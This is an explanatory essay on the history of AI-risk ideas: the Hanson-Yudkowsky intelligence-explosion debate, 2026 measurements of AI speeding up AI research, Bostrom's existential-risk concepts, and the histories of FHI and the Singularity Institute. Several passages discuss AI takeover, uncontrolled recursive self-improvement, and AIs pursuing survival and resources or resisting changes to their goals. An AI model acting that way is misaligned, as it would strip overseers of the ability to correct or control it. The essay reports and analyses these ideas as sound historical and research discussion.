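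They also disagreed about what makes a mind capable. Hanson put more weight on content, the many particular facts and skills a mind holds, and Yudkowsky on architecture, the general design that lets a mind acquire its content. If Hanson was right, a new project would have to gather content slowly or get it from others, and could not easily get far ahead on its own. Their test case was Cyc, a project led by Douglas Lenat, who wrote Eurisko, to build an AI from a vast database of logically connected facts. Hanson thought it promising and Yudkowsky did not. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later attempt to score the debate, lists their predictions about Cyc among the easier ones to judge. Yudkowsky was right about it, because today's leading models learned from examples and not from a database of hand-written facts.

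Hanson did better on the general point. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), traces the intelligence of modern AI to training a predictor "on a very large corpus of data", a process much simpler than designing each ability separately. Several companies use similar designs, and their models learned most of what they know from text that people wrote. Yudkowsky had expected a small group's insight into architecture to be decisive, but a fairly simple architecture became powerful when companies gave it enormous amounts of content and computing.

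### AI research by AI, 2025 and 2026

While the two men were debating, no AI could do useful AI research, so nobody could check who was right. The first careful measurements did not suggest an explosion. According to the *February 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, experienced programmers working on open-source software took 19% longer when they used the models of early 2025, but believed AI had saved them time. METR found that newer models do speed programmers up.

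Models were already improving faster by then. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, used METR's measure of the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. That length had previously doubled about every 210 days, but it doubled every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt estimated that progress was perhaps 50% faster than before, without very large jumps. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. It attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Faster progress can come from a new method, so it does not by itself show that AIs are improving AI.

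METR looked for that feedback at the AI company Anthropic, where a small team spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the change. METR guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year.

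METR's main measure was an index that combines many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. The tests mostly had clear answers, unlike much real research. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the 80% figure, which METR itself called substantially uncertain.

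Even so, the assessment is the best evidence yet that the feedback Yudkowsky described exists. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", a doubling of the pace plausibly due to AI. Cotra calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

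Whether the speed-up will compound still depends on *r*. An intelligence explosion requires the speed-up to keep growing, so a research team that works at a constant 1.7 times its earlier pace would not be enough.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario "AI 2027", changed its mind because of METR's assessment. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly moved and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, because of AI, progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. METR's figures imply roughly the same speed-up, since 80% of an extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Under even the most aggressive version of the group's model, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4%.

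Everyone who wrote the update now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They defined this as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their several methods gave central dates for its arrival ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AIs would surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

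This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods draw on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own figures. The forecast also depends heavily on those numbers. One version of the group's model assumes that AI was multiplying the speed of progress by 1.2 in May 2026 and by 1.7 in November. The extra speed therefore rose from 0.2 to 0.7, and if it rose in the same proportion again, the multiplier would reach nearly 3.5 by May 2027. But METR said it would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of only 1.3 times. If AI caused 80% of that acceleration, its multiplier in November was 1.24, barely more than in May. METR's range is therefore consistent with anything from almost no compounding to an explosion.

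### A sudden fall in the loss

OpenAI provided more evidence in late November, when Pachocki published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of the company's own code kept out of training. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, which developers train it to do before they train it to be a helpful assistant. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the number of equally likely options a model is in effect choosing between fell by about 2% a year until February 2026 and by about 14% a year afterwards.

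Part of the sevenfold acceleration, which looks like the explosion the institute had predicted, comes from an unusually slow period beforehand. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, but almost entirely through later stages of training, which this measure leaves out. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers an ordinary explanation for the break, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up the initial stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research all at once.

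Broader measures support gw's caution. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two indexes of what finished models can do show no such break. In early December, METR researchers suggested, only as a hypothesis, that models may differ in how well they use longer answers. The loss figures therefore show that OpenAI became much better at one stage of training in 2026, but not that AI was the reason.

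Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's response to the graph, which was that nobody on Earth had predicted "which capabilities would fall where on this y-axis". Yudkowsky had made the same complaint in 2013. Developers can now measure their models' progress very precisely, but unlike Fermi they cannot calculate in advance what the next step will make possible.

### How the early picture compares

The institute was right that self-improvement could start early. Anthropic's models seem to be speeding up AI research before they can replace the best human researchers, as the idea of seed AI implied. METR's finding that faster growth in computing did not cause the recent acceleration also gives some support to the institute's emphasis on quality. Better methods caused much of the acceleration, but they relied on a scale of hardware that the founders never expected to need.

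The process looks very different from the one they described. Yudkowsky had imagined a program that understood its own code and rewrote it within hours, on a secret project's computers. Today's models instead help employees write code and run experiments, and the company uses the results to train a successor. Outside estimates that gw cites put the largest training runs at three or four months. In Yudkowsky's nuclear comparison, this resembles a pile that depends on delayed neutrons. Such a process can still grow very quickly, but people have some time to watch and stop it.

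Hanson was right that progress would involve many people and more than one firm. Anthropic and OpenAI both have models near the frontier, and each depends on chips, data and discoveries that others produced. But Hanson expected AI to raise growth gradually across the whole economy. If the AI Futures Project's forecast is correct, AI will take over research inside a few companies before most of the economy has had time to adjust, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected.

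The people closest to recursive self-improvement no longer see starting it as an achievement in itself. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's loss curve in December to help developers agree on limits. He wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

Nobody outside the companies can yet tell whether returns are falling fast enough to prevent an explosion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's assessment as finding no strong diminishing returns so far. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, examines one reason they might appear. Some algorithmic improvements help very little in small training runs but a great deal in large ones, so an AI that improved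 its software without getting more chips would miss part of their benefit. Davidson thinks the effect is probably small, but this depends on how the companies measure their progress, and he has asked them to publish the data needed to find out.

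## Existential risk and big-picture questions at Oxford

Nick Bostrom came to superintelligence through a wider interest in disasters that humanity could never undo. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) described nineteen of them and added catch-all entries for dangers nobody had foreseen. It listed badly programmed superintelligence twice, once because it might kill everyone and once because it might take over and pursue faulty goals. Bostrom had presented an early version at the Foresight Institute's gathering in April 2001, and Robin Hanson and Singularity Institute co-founder Brian Atkins were among those who commented on the paper. FHI opened three years after the paper was published.

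### What makes a risk existential

Bostrom classified risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is a personal, endurable risk. Genocide is local and terminal, while thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. An existential risk is both global and terminal. Bostrom defined it as one in which disaster "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

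A danger can meet this definition even if it later proves imaginary. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know it could not have, but Bostrom still counted the test as an existential risk because people have to act on what they know at the time.

A decade later, Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, revised the definition to require that the extinction be "premature" and that the lost potential be for "desirable future development". Humanity could therefore die out when the universe ran down, having achieved most of what it could, without suffering an existential catastrophe. He also replaced his four types of disaster with four new ones that roughly correspond to the old.

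| 2002 | 2013 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Human extinction | Intelligent life from Earth dies out |
| Crunch | Permanent stagnation | People survive but never develop the most advanced technology |
| Shriek | Flawed realisation | They develop it but gain only a small part of its possible benefit |
| Whimper | Subsequent ruination | A good beginning later goes irreversibly wrong |

Global catastrophe is a much broader category than existential catastrophe. On its *Global Catastrophic Risks* website, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) counted a disaster that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion as a global catastrophe, but not one that killed 10,000 or cost $10 billion. It saw no need to draw an exact line between the two. FHI listed the Black Death, the Spanish flu and both world wars among past global catastrophes. Humanity recovered from all of them, so none was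 existential.

Suppose a plague kills 90% of the world's eight billion people, leaving 800 million, about the world's population in the eighteenth century. If the survivors rebuild, the plague is a global catastrophe but not an existential one. Bostrom stressed that "endurable" did not mean acceptable, but he also called history's worst disasters "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". If the survivors never regain modern technology, perhaps because earlier generations used up the most accessible coal and oil, the same plague is existential, though nobody could be sure which kind of catastrophe it was until long after the deaths.

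Bostrom's reason for separating existential risks from other catastrophes came from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. Most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because the second would also prevent all the generations that might have followed.

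Bostrom also counts it as an existential catastrophe if people abolish war, poverty and early death but keep roughly today's technology for a billion years. In 2013 he called this "plateauing", a form of permanent stagnation, because humanity never reaches technological maturity, which he defined as control over nature and economic productivity close to the highest possible level. A mature civilisation could settle other solar systems, redesign human bodies and build superintelligent minds.

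He treated such a comfortable world as a disaster because of his estimates of how many people could live in the future. If one billion people lived on Earth at a time for a billion years, each for about a century, there would be 10<sup>16</sup> lives. A civilisation that spread through the reachable universe and ran minds on computers could have at least 10<sup>52</sup> lives of ordinary length. The stable world would therefore have only one in 10<sup>36</sup> of the possible lives, which by this measure makes it almost as bad as extinction, though its inhabitants would have no reason to notice anything wrong. The loss consists entirely of people who never exist, so anyone who doubts that this harms somebody can reject the verdict on the stable world and still fear extinction.

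In 2002 Bostrom thought a crunch was much less likely than a bang, and he did not want crunches to dominate people's thinking. In his subjective opinion, it was misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25%. He complained that scholars had written more about the habits of the dung fly than about existential risk.

### Astronomical Waste

In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom examined whether someone who wanted the best possible future should try to bring it about quickly. He began with the utilitarian assumption that a good life is equally valuable whenever it is lived, and that two such lives are twice as valuable as one. Stars are burning up energy that could support enormous numbers of people, so every year's delay in settling the universe wastes an astronomical number of possible lives. This seems to make speed overwhelmingly important.

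But a delay in technology wastes only a small part of the future that extinction would waste entirely. If the universe's resources remain useful for *T* years, a delay of *d* years loses roughly *d*/*T* of the total. Reducing the probability of extinction by *x* saves, on average, a share *x* of the total, so the gain equals the loss when *d* = *xT*. If *T* is a billion years, reducing the risk by one percentage point makes up for a delay of ten million years. No policy could plausibly delay technology for that long, so a utilitarian should put safety before speed.

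In the title, "astronomical waste" refers to what is lost through delay. The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes that later writers usually use the phrase to mean what extinction would destroy, which is nearly the opposite emphasis.

Bostrom drew from such calculations a rule of thumb he called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning any that avoids existential disaster. In 2013 he calculated that even if people never leave Earth, cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would save, on average, 10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>−8</sup> lives, or a hundred million.

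He then gave the larger figure of 10<sup>52</sup> lives a 1% chance of being right and multiplied it by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. The product is 10<sup>30</sup> lives, but he gave it as a hundred billion times a billion, which is 10<sup>20</sup>. His answer was ten billion times too small, but the mistake did not change his conclusion. The method is weak for the same reason. With numbers this large, almost any project said to reduce the risk of extinction even slightly looks better than saving a billion people for certain. The EA Forum satire on rushing Friendly AI exploited this weakness. Bostrom presented maxipok as an aid to setting priorities and accepted that people have other moral aims.

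*Astronomical Waste* (2003) removed the case for speed for its own sake, but it left open which order of inventions was safest, and so whether anyone should hurry to build superintelligence. Yudkowsky's reason for hurrying had been the danger from nanotechnology rather than the losses from delay, and Bostrom had reached a similar view in 2002. He wrote that "getting superintelligence early is desirable" because it could reduce other dangers, while developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. His general policy was "differential technological development", which meant slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones.

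The argument also depends on giving full weight to people who do not yet exist. Bostrom observed in 2002 that if only people already alive count, even a smooth transition to a posthuman world eighty years later could be a major existential risk, because almost all of them would have died before it came. Someone who takes that view has a reason to hurry and accept more danger.

### A goal of understanding

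FHI described its goals in much calmer terms than this argument. Sandberg collected the versions from its website in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), the final report, which he wrote as an oral history.

| Date | FHI's stated aim |
|---|---|
| October 2005 | To be humanity's "best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects" |
| October 2007 | To "pursue big picture questions for humanity" and study how to respond to radical change |
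| October 2008 | To "bring excellent scholarship to bear" on those questions |
| October 2010 | To "bring careful thinking to bear" on them |
| October 2011 | To "clarify the choices that will shape humanity's long-term future" |
| 2016 | To "shed light on crucial considerations for humanity's future" |
| 2017 | To explore "what we can do now to ensure a long flourishing future" |
| 2020 | To explore what people can do now "to ensure a flourishing long-term future" |

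None of these mentions AI or extinction, but the Future of Humanity Institute's first web page, which Bostrom hosted on his own site before the institute had one, also described four research programmes. One was on the biggest threats to the survival of the species, and another was on how molecular manufacturing or AI might change the human future. The other two were on human enhancement, the use of science to improve people's minds, moods and lifespans. The institute was therefore open about these subjects from the start, despite the broad wording.

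The Singularity Institute had said it existed to create a Friendly AI, and it had clearly not done so. FHI aimed to understand humanity's prospects, so it could make progress by publishing a paper. It did not have to build a superintelligence or decide whether anyone should. Its goal was therefore more realistic for a few academics, but also harder to fail at, because nobody can say when humanity has understood its prospects well enough.

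FHI's members wanted to improve humanity's future as well as understand it. At a strategy meeting in 2011 they said FHI was "primarily about improving the future of humanity", and in 2014 they thought they should perhaps add "understanding" to the sentence. According to Sandberg, they always meant to improve the future through research. FHI's public wording also shifted towards improving the future, from evaluating humanity's prospects in 2005 to finding ways to "ensure" good ones in 2017.

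### What FHI did at first

The first major project of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was ENHANCE, a study of the ethics and social effects of human enhancement that the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008. FHI and a neighbouring Oxford centre for practical ethics handled the part on improving thinking and memory. Sandberg writes that they produced the required "deliverables" while trying to protect time for the questions that interested them most.

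The best-known idea from this work is the "reversal test", which Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord published in 2006. If someone thinks it would be bad for people to become more intelligent, the test is to ask whether it would be good for people to become less intelligent. Someone who thinks both changes would be bad needs to explain why the present level is best, because otherwise their objection may only be a preference for the familiar.

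FHI had three salaried researchers besides the director, though Timelines Wiki lists four as joining in 2006. From November 2005 to July 2007, it produced 40 journal papers, about two a month, as well as 43 other articles and book chapters and five books. Another 32 papers were in preparation. The Singularity Institute published far less, but FHI had stronger reasons to publish, because academic funders and the faculty members from outside FHI who sat on its appointment panels expected papers.

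Some of the papers had little to do with FHI's purpose. Sandberg admits that members sometimes did less relevant research "just to pay the bills". He quotes someone who explained online at the time that FHI lacked private donors and so had "to chase academic funding pots". Although the number of papers suggests that FHI's researchers worked hard, it is therefore poor evidence of how much they learned about humanity's prospects.

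FHI also did work that brought little academic credit. In November 2006 it started *Overcoming Bias*, the blog where Hanson and Yudkowsky later debated the intelligence explosion. In May 2007 it held a workshop on whole brain emulation, the copying of a brain's working structure into software, and it published a technical roadmap the next year.

The conference on global catastrophic risks in July 2008 brought its other main interest into the open. Yudkowsky was among the speakers, and AI was one topic of several. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported what participants thought were the chances of various disasters before 2100. Their median answers included these:

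| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Nanotechnological weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

Participants thought that AI and a natural pandemic were equally likely to kill a billion people, but that AI was a hundred times more likely to kill everyone. In Bostrom's terms, they thought humanity would probably endure a pandemic but not AI. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction from any cause was 19%. Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and people who attend a conference on catastrophe are likely to be more worried than most.

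The book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković, came out the same month. According to the Oxford Martin School (*Global Catastrophic Risks*, 2008), the book's 25 experts covered natural disasters, nuclear war, terrorism, climate change, biological weapons, totalitarianism, social collapse, nanotechnology and AI. Martin Rees, who later helped found CSER, wrote the foreword.

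### How a chapter became *Superintelligence*

By 2010 FHI was winding down its work on enhancement. Its researchers had concluded that the technology would matter less in the coming years than AI or catastrophic risks. The academic debate had also settled into fixed positions, so another paper was unlikely to change much.

Bostrom began a book about existential risk in 2009. The chapter on AI kept growing until it replaced the rest of the project. In January 2011 FHI held its first conference on AI and circulated an early manuscript among the participants. Demis Hassabis, who had recently co-founded the AI company DeepMind, gave a talk there. FHI then hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to work on technical AI safety. Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology theorist, also joined in 2011.

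In *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), Bostrom argued that intelligence and goals are largely independent, so a superintelligence could pursue almost any aim, however trivial or harmful. He called this the orthogonality thesis. He added that very different goals lead to some of the same intermediate aims, because an AI will usually be better able to achieve its goal if it survives and acquires resources. Den Otter had argued much the same in 2000, against Yudkowsky's early trust in objective morality.

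Bostrom also proposed a simple model of the speed of an intelligence explosion, in which a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the "optimisation power" that goes into improving it, divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. The model describes the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Hanson neatly, but provides no measurement that could settle it.

Much of the book developed ideas that people at the Singularity Institute and on mailing lists had discussed for years. Bostrom set them out systematically and, as an Oxford professor publishing with a university press, reached readers those discussions never had. The book became a bestseller, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it publicly. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough's history in the magazine *Asterisk*, quotes Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and later led OpenAI,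 calling the book "the best thing I've seen" on AI risk.

### Money, university rules and closure

FHI's funders shaped its work for its first decade. The James Martin school at Oxford gave £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, and expected its institutes to explain how their research could change the world. The Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute* dates the end of the school's direct funding to 2012, but Sandberg records another £1.2 million from a related programme until 2014. The reinsurance company Amlin gave £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016 for research on whether insurers endangered the whole industry by relying on the same models. The research produced a method for scoring this danger, but Sandberg concedes that it was "not a natural fit".

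*Superintelligence* attracted donors who wanted FHI to pursue its own priorities. FHI researchers received $1.8 million from FLI's first round of grants in 2015. The foundation Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was more than five times what the Martin school had given since 2006. FHI set up teams to study biological risks and how governments and companies should manage AI, and grew to about 40 staff.

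FHI's stated goals changed over the same period. In 2008, when it depended on academic approval, it made the modest promise of "excellent scholarship". On its website, it began to describe its goal as making "the greatest positive difference" in 2016, and as ensuring a flourishing future in 2017. Sandberg says that effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, influenced how FHI chose its topics, and the 2016 phrase sounds like that movement's language. He doesn't say that money caused the changes.

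More money made FHI's position at Oxford harder. The institute belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy but employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers, and found it almost impossible to appoint senior people from other disciplines. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Staff calculated that it took 308 emails to get one small grant into their account after the funder and the university had both approved it, and they named this amount of work "the Oxford".

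The faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020, so a large part of the £13.3 million remained unspent. Researchers left, and in 2021 the team working on AI governance, by then FHI's largest, became an independent organisation. FHI lost the ability to update its website in 2022, so the 2020 statement of its goal was the last. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

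Former staff believed that the freeze was meant to stifle them. Oxford has given only a general statement, and the faculty's chair declined to comment to Ough, so the surviving history comes mostly from FHI's side, though it includes serious criticism of FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 in a letter complaining that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research before relations with the university. Sandberg agrees that FHI neglected university politics. Bostrom had tried to protect his researchers from administration so that they could think. This helped them do unusual work, but it damaged the relationship with the university that FHI needed to stay open.

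### Whose potential?

The month FHI closed, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published *The TESCREAL Bundle*, an attack on the family of ideas FHI belonged to. The acronym covers seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism and effective altruism. Gebru and Torres traced them to twentieth-century eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. They argued that the movements' shared goal of a posthuman utopia drives the race to build general-purpose AI, and that talk of saving humanity from such AI serves the same goal while diverting attention from people AI already harms. They wanted developers to build systems with narrow, well-defined purposes because engineers can test such systems.

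They charge that the concept of existential risk presents a transhumanist ambition as a matter of safety. Bostrom's own papers contain evidence for this. In 2002 he defined a crunch as the permanent loss of humanity's chance to "develop into posthumanity". In 2013 he wrote that permanently ruling out a transformation of human nature might be an existential catastrophe. His 2002 list of risks also included "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children, although he thought this far too slow to matter. Two of FHI's first four programmes were about enhancement.

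The historical part of the charge is weaker. A danger can be real whatever the people who first described it hoped for, and someone can fear an engineered plague without wanting a posthuman future. FHI also gave up most of its enhancement research when it decided that catastrophes and AI were more urgent, which it is unlikely to have done if its work on risk were only a cover for enhancement.

Bostrom could also answer that the definition has to allow for humanity to change. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the transhumanist think tank IEET, describes a scenario in which our descendants evolve over millions of years into a different and better species. If an existential risk were defined as the end of *Homo sapiens*, this good outcome would count as one. Bostrom avoided the problem in 2013 by using "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth.

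He offered two broader defences in the same paper. The first was that people with very different moral views have reasons to prevent an existential catastrophe. They may feel loyalty to a project that many generations share, want to pass on what they inherited, or believe that God would not want them to destroy the world. The second was that nobody yet knows what the best future would be, so people should keep their options open and try to become wiser before choosing.

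These are strong reasons to prevent extinction, but much weaker reasons to treat the peaceful, unchanging world as a comparable disaster, because that world continues the shared project and passes on the inheritance. *Existential Risk Is Badly Named*, a post on the EA Forum, makes the same point. It proposes separate names because most moral views would give priority to preventing extinction, while the importance of preventing stagnation depends on more particular values. Bostrom described stagnation as a category with "purely descriptive criteria". Its definition is descriptive, but listing it beside extinction as a catastrophe requires a judgement about what matters.

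Philosophers sympathetic to the concept of existential catastrophe also find it unclear. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) considers whether to define such a catastrophe by lost potential or by lost expected value, which is the average value of possible futures weighted by their probabilities. If an event reduces the chance of a wonderful future from one in two to one in a million, humanity keeps its potential but loses nearly all of its expected value.

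Keeping options open comes closest to answering Gebru and Torres, because it supports a long pause in developing a dangerous technology, though not a permanent stop. *Astronomical Waste* implies that even millions of years of delay could be worthwhile. But if every country agreed never to build a superintelligence, and the agreement held forever, Bostrom's 2013 definition could count that as an existential catastrophe, even though many people would call it a complete success for safety. This is because building such minds is one of the abilities he expected a mature civilisation to have.

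## Ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society

While FHI studied humanity's prospects at Oxford, the Singularity Institute repeatedly revised its stated purpose. In its tax returns up to 2006, it said that it meant to create a Friendly AI. By 2013 its stated aim was a good outcome, whoever created the AI. Timelines Wiki quotes the tax returns, and the institute's strategic plan of August 2011 contains another version.

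| From | Stated purpose | Document |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | "developing safe, stable, and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence" | Tax return |
| 2010 | To "develop the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI, support research by others, and "improve the probability of humanity surviving future technological advances" | Tax returns for 2010 to 2012 |
| August 2011 | To "ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society" | Strategic plan |
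| 2013 | To "ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact" | Tax return |

The institute's 2007 purpose was close to its original one. It still expected to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle almost any intellectual task.

The wording changed more in 2010. The institute now said it would develop theory and help other people do research. It also wanted to improve humanity's chances against new technology of any kind, including engineered plagues, although this broader subject was really FHI's. That aim is easy to meet, since almost any useful work improves those chances a little.

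A promise to "ensure" the outcome was much harder to live up to, because it made the institute responsible for the result. But the institute now said less about its own part, since the new sentence left out who would create the intelligence.

The tax returns for 2011 and 2012 kept the 2010 wording, although the plan had already adopted "ensure", so for more than a year donors and the tax authority read different statements of purpose. Most likely nobody had updated the form, which means that a change on a return may appear well after the organisation changed its mind.

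To achieve its 2013 purpose, the institute said it would do research, raise awareness, give advice and, "as necessary, implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals". Building the AI, which had been its whole purpose in 2000, was now a last resort. The institute gave no criteria for when this would become necessary, which left the decision to its leaders.

Its staff had explained their thinking in February 2011 to Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who came away unconvinced. According to Karnofsky's notes (2011), they said their mission was "ultimately to ensure that FAI [Friendly AI] gets built before UFAI [unFriendly AI]". On this view a good result depends on who builds the AI first, so the institute would have to build it itself if it could not rely on anyone else. The staff were still doing preparatory work, and thought the eventual project might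 cost several million dollars a year. They were also wary of publishing anything that would help people build general AI, because the wrong project might use it.

### What a guarantee could cover

The institute did not claim it could guarantee how the future would turn out. In their 2010 summary, Yudkowsky and colleagues distinguished what an AI achieves from what it tries to achieve, using the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Nobody could have proved by inspecting the program that it would win, but an inspector could have confirmed that it was searching for winning positions. Because computer chips carry out code almost perfectly, Yudkowsky and colleagues hoped for very strong guarantees about an AI's motives, including how it would rewrite itself.

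They thought self-modification required this degree of certainty. An AI can learn from a failed plan and try again, but an AI that is improving itself might make a million changes to its code in a row, any of which could be catastrophic. If each change independently has a probability *p* of causing disaster, the chance of surviving all of them is (1 − *p*)<sup>1,000,000</sup>. When *p* is one in a million, that is only 37%. To raise it to 99%, *p* must fall to about one in a hundred million, and a tester would need some 300 million trials without a failure to be 95% confident of a rate that low. A mathematical proof could replace those trials if its assumptions held.

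A Friendly AI was expected to protect its goals from being changed, much as Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people. The hard part is designing a mind that prefers to be Friendly in the first place and correctly predicts the effects of the changes it makes to itself.

The Deep Blue comparison depends on people being able to find an AI's goals by reading its code. Deep Blue's programmers specified what it should look for. Today's leading models learn from examples, and researchers can only partly interpret the billions of numbers that result. Companies ended up building a kind of AI for which nobody can yet give the guarantee the institute had in mind.

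### The plan of August 2011

The Singularity Institute's plan set out three strategies for ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society: solving open problems in the theory of Friendly AI and related fields, attracting people and money, and running the organisation better. Only four of the plan's twenty numbered tasks came under research. Three were to clarify the open problems, put researchers to work on them, and estimate the size of the risk from AI. The other was to recruit by looking for talent at universities, programming contests and the Mathematical Olympiad.

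The plan ranked research as the top priority for 2011 and 2012, partly because published papers would make the institute more credible and so help it raise money. Outreach came next, then better management and the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference. The Summit would spread the institute's message, bring in funds and "sometimes" attract leading researchers to problems related to AI.

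LessWrong, the institute's website for discussing how to reason well, was a less direct route to safe AI. The institute hoped that some readers would become supporters and that others would help solve technical problems, as readers had already done in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. It also wanted more critical thinkers in the wider world, whom it could draw on for recruiting, projects and fundraising. The researchers it found would then have to solve the theoretical problems, and somebody would have to build an AI that used their solution.

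This route would be worthwhile even if very few LessWrong readers became researchers at the institute. The site had more than 100,000 visitors a month. If one in ten thousand had the right talent, and one in ten of those joined, the institute would gain one researcher. That would have mattered because it planned to hire only two more full-time researchers even if its fundraising grew by $500,000. It would also use the extra money to run a summer programme for mathematically gifted young people, offer prizes, and invite professors to spend sabbaticals there.

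Recruitment took up the time of researchers the institute already had. If fundraising held steady, Yudkowsky would "finish writing his rationality books and return to Friendly AI research". The institute's best-known researcher had therefore put his research aside to try to recruit other people to do it.

### The Summits, OpenCog and LessWrong

The institute founded the Singularity Summit with Ray Kurzweil and Peter Thiel, and held the first one at Stanford in May 2006. It ran seven in all, in the San Francisco area and New York. Bailey (2007) reported in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, written for *Reason* magazine, that about 600 people came to the second, in September 2007. They considered the question in the title and whether a superintelligence might turn the whole Earth, including its people, into computing material. The 2007 Summit cost $101,577,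 or about $170 per attendee. The institute began charging for admission and accepting sponsors in 2008, and by 2011 the Summit was attracting about 1,000 people a year.

The institute's plan named three speakers who had gone on to do important work related to its mission: the philosopher David Chalmers, the economist James Miller and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Omohundro is a doubtful example, because his talk at the second Summit, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007), was already about AI that improves itself. The Summit may have brought him listeners and collaborators, but it can't have introduced him to the subject.

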